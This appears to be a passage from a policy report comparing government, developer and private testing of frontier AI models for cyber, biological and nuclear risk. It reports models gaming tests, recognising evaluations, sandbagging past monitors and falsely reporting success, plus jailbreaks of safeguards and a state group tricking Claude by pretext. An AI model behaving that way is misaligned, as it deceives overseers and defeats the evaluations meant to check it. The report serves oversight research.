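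Private testers' lack of classified information matters less for some threats than for others. Many software flaws are public, and private security firms know a lot about criminal hackers because they investigate break-ins. A good private team can probably judge whether a model would help an ordinary ransomware gang. It will struggle much more to judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because it may not legally be able to learn the right answers, or help a foreign spy unit whose methods only the NSA has seen.

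The government could give auditors security clearances so that they can test models against classified threats. Federally funded research centers already have clearances, and some commercial contractors do too, but the centers depend on the agencies that fund them and the contractors may want developers as clients. Officials would still decide who gets a clearance and which secrets to share, so the auditors would no longer be fully independent of the government.

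Alternatively, the government could run the secret test and tell the auditor only whether the model passed. That would protect the intelligence, but the government would be doing the testing that the auditor was supposed to take over. Private auditors can check a company's controls in place of officials, but they need officials' help to judge the most secret threats.

### Stopping attacks without testing models

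Some critics think all these proposals pay too much attention to models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that whether a model causes harm depends mostly on how and where someone uses it. For example, a model writing a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the danger is in a link or attachment that the model may never receive. The recipient's email provider can scan links and attachments.

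*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) favors policies that make society more resilient over policies that try to keep capable models away from people who would misuse them. On this view, a government that fears hackers should help software makers and hospitals patch their systems. If it fears engineered viruses, it should make sure DNA synthesis companies screen their orders, and if it fears fraud, it should pay for more police.

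The argument is especially strong when adversaries are well equipped. If ten models can exploit the same software flaw, and nine of their developers test them carefully and add excellent safeguards, an attacker can still use the tenth. Patching the flaw protects the software against all ten models and against human hackers who don't use AI. It also protects against stolen and foreign models, which no American developer or auditor can control.

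Software contains far more flaws than engineers can patch at once, and hurried patches have caused outages at banks and airlines. If tests show that models have moved from breaking into ordinary websites to breaking into factory controls, engineers know to fix the factory controls first.

Downstream defenses can also fail in ways that only a test will reveal. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 got past a DNA screening method. A DNA company relying on that method could have followed every rule and still filled an order the method should have caught. Screening also doesn't stop someone who can make the DNA in their own laboratory.

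Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this reply. They recommend red-teaming, led by third parties with the right incentives, to give early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. They therefore object mainly to using a test as proof that a model is safe to release. Their objection is much weaker against a test whose results go to the people who patch software and screen DNA orders.

Audits do badly by this measure. Under AB 1405 the audit report goes to the audited company, and under the Accord it goes to that company's board. In Illinois a hospital or a DNA company can read the published copy, but the developer may have blacked out the details they would need to protect themselves.

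## Whether government testers find what developers miss

Supporters of testing by the NSA, by CAISI and by private auditors all assume that an outside tester will find things a developer doesn't. The public evidence on this comes from a few cases in which outsiders tested a model alongside its developer.

### Joint tests of safeguards

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the two government institutes. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, to learn how the system worked. It then attacked the product after its release in July.

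CAISI found two new flaws in OpenAI's agent. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found a way past those protections with an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

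This is the clearest published example of a government tester finding flaws a developer had missed, because OpenAI had already released the product. OpenAI fixed the flaws quickly, but apparently after customers had begun using the product.

UK AISI began working with OpenAI in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being adapted to each one. OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policies, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous content. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

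The two teams met about once a week, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by repairing software and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its filters. It did not say how many of these fixes were in place before each release. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were much stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

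Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account of the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Both institutes tested several versions before release and kept testing afterwards. Anthropic gave them models with every level of protection from none to full, documents on the filters' design and known weaknesses, and the filters' live scores. During critical phases the teams were in touch every day.

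The testers found several ways past the filters. Anthropic patched some of them, but one led it to redesign the system because a patch would have left similar weaknesses in place. The redesign suggests the testers had found a new kind of problem. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using another recent jailbreak to improve its safeguards. It did not say which institute had found which weakness, or which ones it had fixed before release.

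The public knows about these flaws only from the companies whose products had them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that CAISI's work had led to security improvements, but it reported no findings and referred readers to the companies' posts. UK AISI also left the details to the companies. In December 2024, by contrast, the governments had published their own findings in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

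UK AISI later tested OpenAI's safeguards against hacking. The institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports.

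The institute had similar success with the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to block these specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

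OpenAI had run its own automated search for such jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips, or about 80 years on a single chip. The best universal jailbreak it found initially let an attacker complete 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. Four private firms also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before launch.

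UK AISI evidently found jailbreaks that OpenAI had not yet blocked. It is much harder to tell whether the institute was better at finding them than the private firms, which had similar access to the safeguards. OpenAI did not say whether the firms found the same jailbreaks, or how much of its own search came after the institute's reports. It also gave no success rate for the institute's jailbreaks to compare with the 10 percent.

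An outsider would probably find this harder than the short times suggest. The institute could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, and could immediately see how the filters had labeled each attempt. A criminal would have none of this access, though a patient state team might make up for it by trying for months.

### Dangers that developers found themselves

Developers have also reported alarming findings about their own models. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for hacking in September.

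OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind the company's decision. OpenAI's experts told Astra to find previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and in the core of an operating system, and to break into both. The experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the normal protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

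Irregular, a private security lab, also tested Astra. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, the kind OpenAI's Critical level concerns. Irregular's results alone would have given OpenAI a much weaker reason to call Astra Critical.

The difference may come from the test conditions. Irregular kept the model off the public internet, while OpenAI allowed web access and let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once. The targets also differed, and the two teams may have meant different things by "hardened".

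OpenAI's staff also did better than outsiders at finding jailbreaks for Astra. Four private firms found none that met the company's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and took steps to block them, but did not say whether they would have met the same criteria. Its staff could read Astra's reasoning and the internal rules for the safeguards, while the firms received more limited feedback on which requests the safeguards had blocked.

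These comparisons show that outsiders can miss a danger that a developer finds with better access. The outsiders were private firms, so the comparisons do not show that a government institute would have missed the same things.

Developers and outside testers sometimes agree. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was below its High level for AI self-improvement, and METR judged that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. Anthropic likewise reports that outside tests of Claude Opus 5.5 matched its own finding on AI research. Such agreement is more reassuring when the testers use separate evidence. METR relied partly on incident reports that OpenAI shared, so an important omission from those reports could have misled both.

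A system card can also include results from two testers that aren't comparable. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five hacking tests of its own together with UK AISI's tests on simulated networks. If the results differed, the reason could be that the tests were different rather than who ran them.

### Why both kinds of tester miss things

A tester who had stopped after 24 hours would have concluded that Astra could not break into the browser. Government testers are especially likely to stop too soon because they often get a model shortly before its release. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier model that closely resembles the final one. That would give the institute more time, but it would then have to show that the results also apply to the released model.

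Elicitation is also harder for outsiders, who depend on the developer for access and advice. But a developer can still design a bad test. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill, but OpenAI suspected that some of the security flaws in the test were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it had memorized. In a biology test, some earlier versions of the model used a label in the test software to work out how many answers were correct. OpenAI has since retired that test.

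Models can also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently than they would with customers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined both how readily models distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do it. The two can differ because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could often do this, according to a passage the commentator thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

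Most published figures count only the cases in which a model shows some sign of recognizing the test, usually in its written reasoning. OpenAI published several of these figures in its GPT-5.6 system card, and Forkast, a trade news site, reported the figure for Astra. Apollo Research, a private organization that studies deception by AI models, produced many of these results.

| Model | Tester | Test | Samples with signs of recognition |
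|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental OpenAI model, September 2025 | OpenAI and Apollo | Repeated over one training run | Rose from 2% to 20.6% |
| An early version of GPT-5.5 | Apollo | Alignment tests | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo | Alignment tests | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Would the model sabotage safety research? | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Would it continue sabotage that had already begun? | 9% |
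| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo | High reasoning effort | 41.1% |

The tests differ too much to show a trend from one model to the next. Even where Apollo compared two models directly, it warned that Sol's lower figure could mean either that Sol noticed tests less often or that it showed less of what it noticed. Sol was also often wrong about what a test was for, completely misunderstanding the purpose in about 70 percent of samples in one of Apollo's tests. A model that guesses wrong may change its behavior in ways the tester doesn't expect.

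Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters most for tests of behavior, such as whether it will sabotage research. This could also distort tests of skill if the model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When Apollo gave Sol a reason to answer questions incorrectly, Sol's accuracy did not fall. Astra is more worrying because, when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could do badly on purpose without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI has seen this largely in tests that encourage such evasion, so it is not evidence that Astra hides its skills from ordinary testers. But if a future model did hide its skills, the developer and the government could both record the same falsely low score.

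Testers can disagree about a model even when they have the same results. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often in METR's tests, for example by exploiting faults in the test software, so METR had to decide how to count those attempts.

Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It completes four honestly, fails three and cheats on the other three. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40 percent. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent, and if the tester leaves out the three cheating attempts, it is 4 in 7, or about 57 percent. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50 percent, so counting cheating as failure would normally put it below 20 hours, and the other two methods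 would put it above.

For Sol, METR's estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. METR did not consider the result a robust measure of what Sol could do. If a company had published only the lowest figure and a government only the highest, the difference would have come from how they counted the same attempts, but readers might have thought that one of them had missed something important.

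### What a fair comparison would need

The published cases show that government testers sometimes find serious weaknesses that developers missed. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because companies and governments choose which cases to publish. A company has much more reason to describe a flaw it fixed in a day than one it can't fix. Governments also keep some results secret, including most of what the NNSA learns about models and nuclear weapons. The secret cases could be the most impressive ones, since some involve the subjects companies know least about, or they could contain little that developers had not already found.

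The published government findings are also mostly about jailbreaks and product security. Such findings matter little against an enemy who has stolen the model and removed its safeguards. CAISI and UK AISI have therefore shown that they can improve a developer's safety review, but the public cases provide much less evidence on whether their testing gives their countries better warning of what enemies could do.

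A fair comparison would give the government's testers and the company's testers the same version of the model and its safeguards. Otherwise, the government might find a flaw in a prototype that the company would have fixed anyway. Both teams would also need equal access, time and computing power, and they would have to agree in advance on what counts as a serious finding.

Each team would then record its findings before seeing the other's. UK AISI already does part of this by writing down its methods and drafting the form of its report before it receives a model. But it also asks developers for their internal test results to calibrate its own. This is sensible when the aim is to find as many dangers as possible in a few weeks, but afterwards it is hard to tell what the institute would have found alone.

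Separate records would also help the teams estimate how many flaws neither had found. Suppose the company finds 20 and the government finds 12, with 6 on both lists. Half of the government's findings are then new to the company. The government has also found 6 of the company's 20 flaws, or 30 percent. If it has found 30 percent of all the flaws there are, its 12 findings imply a total of

12 ÷ 0.3 = 40.

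Together the teams have found 20 + 12 − 6 = 26 different flaws, so about 14 remain. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low, so the true number left is probably more than 14.

A private team should take the same test. If it also found six flaws that the company had missed, the company would learn that it needed more testers, but not that they had to work for the government. The comparison should include some threats that can't be tested for without the government's secret intelligence, with cleared staff scoring the results, so that the value of that intelligence is measured fairly.

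The main drawback of keeping the findings separate is delay, since the company can't fix a flaw until it hears about it. A few days would usually matter little for an unreleased model that the company stores securely. But if a team found a flaw in a product customers were already using, it should report the flaw at once and record when it did so, even if that spoiled part of the comparison.

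## Testing for cyberattack

A fair comparison between two teams of testers needs a score that both accept, which is easier to produce for hacking than for most other dangerous skills. A program can score each attempt, so nobody has to grade a written plan or handle a pathogen. This helps explain why governments began with hacking, the only skill that the classified American benchmark covers.

Models have also quickly become better at hacking. In spring 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time.

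Testing how well a model can attack systems also shows a government how useful it could be to defenders, because the model can find the same weaknesses for a system's owner. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how UK AISI used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), discusses using AI to harden systems, investigate threats and automate the response.

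### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Single-skill tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges | Whether a model can find and exploit one weakness | Whether it can put dozens of steps together |
| Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks | Whether a model can carry an attack through to the end | Whether it would succeed against people who fight back |
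| Trials with human attackers | How much faster or further people get with the model's help | How real groups would choose targets and use what they steal |
| Investigations of real attacks | What attackers have done with AI | What they could do but haven't, and attacks nobody noticed |

UK AISI began with public capture-the-flag challenges and later built its own cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

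The institute still uses single tasks to measure how fast models improve, because it has many of them and can give each new model the same set. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. Like METR, the institute defines a model's time horizon as the time people need for tasks the model can complete, but it requires the model to succeed in 80 percent of attempts instead of half. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text a model reads or writes) for each task.

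In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The difference matters for planning defenses. The waterworks in the earlier example needed two years to replace their equipment, and in that time a 16-minute horizon would grow to about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

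Leaving out any one model changed the February estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks gave a similar estimate, 4.2 months. But UK AISI warns that the trend is not a forecast, and the next two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed far above it.

UK AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the institute lifted the token limit. The institute therefore could no longer tell how long a task would have to be before these models began to fail.

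### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a range that simulates an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether the model could get in from outside.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. An attacker who could try several times without being noticed would have a much better chance than 3 in 10.

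In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished 3. The improvement in Mythos Preview might be luck, since two versions with the same true success rate of 45 percent would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, UK AISI's range for attacks on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before. The older version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery.

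Both networks were easy targets because they had no security staff and few defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. The institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), along with a technical report that Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes in detail.

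Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for office work, administration and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

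The models started with a computer connected to the network and no login details. UK AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research area and gave them no hints. To prove it had succeeded, a model had to produce a secret value belonging to the area's main administrator account, which a program could check.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to pass the test. Two did, in every run except one by GPT-6 Astra that ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

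| Range | Reported | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
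| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

News reports gave different times for the same test. The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took "just over five hours", while Help Net Security gave 15.4 hours. Both figures are correct. The first is for the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The second is for the median run, which cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The median is the better guide to what an attacker could expect, but a defender should also plan for the fastest run.

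The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, the institute thinks this supports OpenAI's judgement that both models are at its Critical level for hacking. Their behavior is close to the new kind of attack in OpenAI's definition of Critical, but a test on a single simulated company is much weaker evidence that they could break into many well-defended critical systems.

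Twelve successes out of 12 also leave the model's true success rate on this network uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 74 to 100 percent. Running the test another hundred times would narrow the interval but would not show how the model does on a different network.

### How realistic the test was

Several of the conditions made the attack easier than it would be at a well-run company:

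- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but neither people nor AI systems were there to respond to an alarm.
- Some of Windows' built-in protections were off because they did not work well inside the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the setup of a router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to fight their way into.

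The last of these changed what UK AISI was testing. The models still had no login details, but they began from what the institute calls "assumed compromise", as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result therefore mostly measures what an intruder can do after getting in. The mistake matters less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start. It still failed every time, so the Astra models were much better at the rest of the attack.

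Lack of internet access also held the models back. UK AISI had tightened its controls on internet access after agents in an earlier test acted against real people, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could all have improved the results.

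It is harder to say whether the network itself was too easy. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organizations now use cloud services with their own protections. But it had no real users or forgotten old equipment, which give attackers easy ways into many real networks. The goal was also narrow, since a real attacker who had taken over the administrator's account would still have to find the valuable research and copy it unnoticed.

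There is some evidence that the models' skill extends beyond simulations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in real products, including a widely used database system and mobile devices. GPT-5.6 Sol had missed several of the flaws that Astra found and exploited.

### What adversaries could gain

How much a model like Astra would help an attacker depends on what the attacker lacks. The gang in the hospital example didn't know how to get from one infected laptop to the central server. Zero Energy tests a very similar skill, so a model that succeeds at it could give the gang what it lacked.

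The gang would still need a model without working safeguards. In response to the results, OpenAI said that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that customers need separate verification to use its hacking functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian news report. These restrictions should stop many criminals for now, since they lack the inside information that helped UK AISI get round earlier OpenAI safeguards.

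A hostile state already employs people who can take over a company network. A model would let it attack many more networks at once. If every run cost $168, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 runs, so money for the model would no longer be much of a limit. The state would instead be short of ways to get into networks and avoid detection, and perhaps of analysts to read what it stole.

A commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding software flaws, the advantage will go to whoever is better at the things AI can't yet do. It suggests these include niche skills, operations against physical equipment, and the use of insiders. An intelligence service that accepts this might pay less attention to how many skilled hackers a hostile state employs and more to whom that state is recruiting inside power companies.

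Attackers may also get an equivalent model with no safeguards. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, because UK AISI's work suggests they are four to six months behind the best closed models. They were six to ten months behind in the institute's 2025 tests. However, UK AISI warned earlier in the year that the recent gap does not show whether open-weight models will match sudden jumps like Mythos Preview's.

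### Attacks by people using AI

Criminals and spies already use models that cannot complete a whole attack alone. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations around the world and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a handful of key decisions. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for a security firm. Claude sometimes hindered them by falsely reporting success.

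The campaign took place months before Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, so the model the spies used would probably have failed UK AISI's test. It still helped them break into real organizations. A model that can't complete an attack alone may be very useful to people who can choose its targets and correct its mistakes, so a failed range test is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

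The account comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude the spies used, and outsiders could check little of it. Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude did also does not measure uplift, because a capable state group might have broken into the same organizations without AI, though more slowly.

Much less is public about the attacks of late 2026. The Jakarta Post reported that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions "AI-enabled", and that some of the department's services were still offline a week later. Neither report names an attacker or explains what the AI did. "AI-enabled" could describe anything from a well-written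 email to a model that ran the whole attack. The attacks are evidence that governments are vulnerable, but until investigators publish more, they can't confirm or contradict the results from Zero Energy.

### The NCSC's response

The NCSC published its advice, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day as UK AISI's results. Haigh wrote that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He based this partly on the poor security the NCSC commonly sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his warning that the simulated network may be more secure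 than many real ones.

The NCSC told organizations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also advised them to:

- disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need it, and know who is responsible for the rest;
- fix weaknesses within hours, not days;
- watch continuously for intruders and be able to isolate and restore affected systems;
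- replace old internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor, or take them offline;
- protect administrator accounts, use passkeys where possible, keep tested backups and practice responding to an attack.

Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new. The NCSC and its partners had also been warning about AI for some time. In June, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint statement from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand), gave the timeline for a transformation of hacking as "not years, it is months". In November, the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed. UK AISI added a measured result that a security manager can show to a board that has put off replacing old equipment.

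The NCSC can also combine such a result with information that UK AISI's test doesn't provide. Its threat assessments, such as *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, draw on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and academic research. The NCSC can therefore judge which hostile groups are likely to use the new capability and warn their probable targets, without publishing how it knows.

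The results fit the advice to respond quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took more than five hours, so a security team that shut out the attacker within five hours of the start would have stopped all 12 runs. A team that took 15.4 hours would have stopped only about half. These times come from a single network. An attacker who runs several copies of a model at once might be faster, and a model that has to hide might be slower. The times still give a company a rough target for its response, which a pass-or-fail result would not.

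### The missing tests

The biggest gap in the evidence is how models perform against defenders who respond. In April UK AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents. Zero Energy has automatic protection, but no one to investigate an alarm, disconnect a machine or change a password. According to Mathur, the next version will isolate the parts of the network better and test models starting from outside the network and from inside it. Those changes will help to show whether models can get in, but not whether a security team could remove them.

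A cyber range with a security team would help most, because companies need to know whether to spend money on making their systems harder to break into or on hiring more security staff. The defenders should not know when an attack will begin, or they will be more alert than a real team usually is. They should also have to deal with the false alarms that real users cause. UK AISI could then measure how often the model reaches its goal before the team stops it, and how long the team takes to notice.

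Such a test would take a lot of staff time, because twelve runs of 15.4 hours come to about 185 hours and the institute would need several people on duty throughout. It could instead use an AI system as the defender in most runs and people in a few, to check that the AI gives similar results. The institute could also learn from existing hacking competitions for people. Anthropic has entered Claude in some of these, including one in which teams defend networks against live attackers.

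Trials with human attackers should come next. UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a person, and GTG-1002 suggests that people can get much more out of a model than it achieves alone. The trials should use a defended network rather than Zero Energy in its present form, where a model already succeeds every time and a person could not improve its success rate. UK AISI could give the same model to beginners, experienced criminal investigators playing a ransomware gang, and professional government hackers, and have similar groups attack without it. The government would have to prepare for many more attackers if the beginners gained most, and would have more to fear from the states it already watches if the professionals did.

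## Testing for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

The NCSC can compare a hacking test with real break-ins, but testers who assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction have very few real cases to learn from. Successful biological attacks are extremely rare, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, because people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise and resources. Testers can't study a large set of failed attempts to find the step where attackers usually fail, and they can't wait for a successful attack, which could kill millions.

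A company that misjudges such a risk could never pay for the damage, so the public has a strong interest in a second opinion. For nuclear weapons, another reason to involve the government is that a company usually can't tell whether its model's answers are right.

### Nuclear secrets

American law classifies most knowledge about nuclear weapons as Restricted Data. Federal regulations in the eCFR define this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of nuclear material or its use for energy, except what the government has declassified. The category dates from 1946, when Congress kept the strict controls of the wartime bomb project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*.

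Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even from public sources, whereas most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work. Three years later it sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, over an article on the hydrogen bomb that the writer had pieced together from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together, and the judge temporarily blocked publication.

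Language models are very good at combining published ideas, which makes them hard for a company to test on nuclear weapon design. To grade a model's answers, the company needs a list of correct ones, which would be Restricted Data. Hiring physicists to work out the answers from scratch would not help, because their work would be Restricted Data too. Federal rules allow permits for access to such data, but a company with a permit would still have to keep the answers from most of its staff.

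The replies could also be illegal. Zhang and Henderson think a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, and that an open-weight model might itself count as secret if users could retrieve the information from it. This is a prediction about what courts would do, and the *Progressive* ruling does not bind other judges. But a developer can't recall an open-weight model if the prediction is right. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to set clear thresholds and a procedure that small developers can use, since private talks with officials work only for a few large companies. They also warn that the federal law might override state rules on nuclear risks from AI.

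### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

The NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The agency then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that it had developed with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. It works like a spam filter, sorting conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. Building it required the NNSA to share its judgement without sharing its secrets, and Anthropic to have the classifier checked without handing over its customers' conversations. They did this in three steps:

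1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about weapons development from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that Anthropic's staff could read.
2. Anthropic built the classifier from the list. It then used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, both worrying and harmless, and ran them through the classifier. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
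3. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly. Anthropic made changes and repeated the exercise.

Anthropic could thus learn that a question was dangerous without learning the answer. Some information still leaks, because a list of questions that worry weapons experts contains clues about what matters in building a weapon, but the NNSA evidently thought the list was worth sharing anyway.

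The classifier labeled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly and raised no false alarms, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that it missed 5.2 percent of the harmful ones.

The figures also show what kind of test this was. If all the errors were missed harmful prompts, and *p* is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

1 − 0.052*p* = 0.962, so *p* ≈ 0.73.

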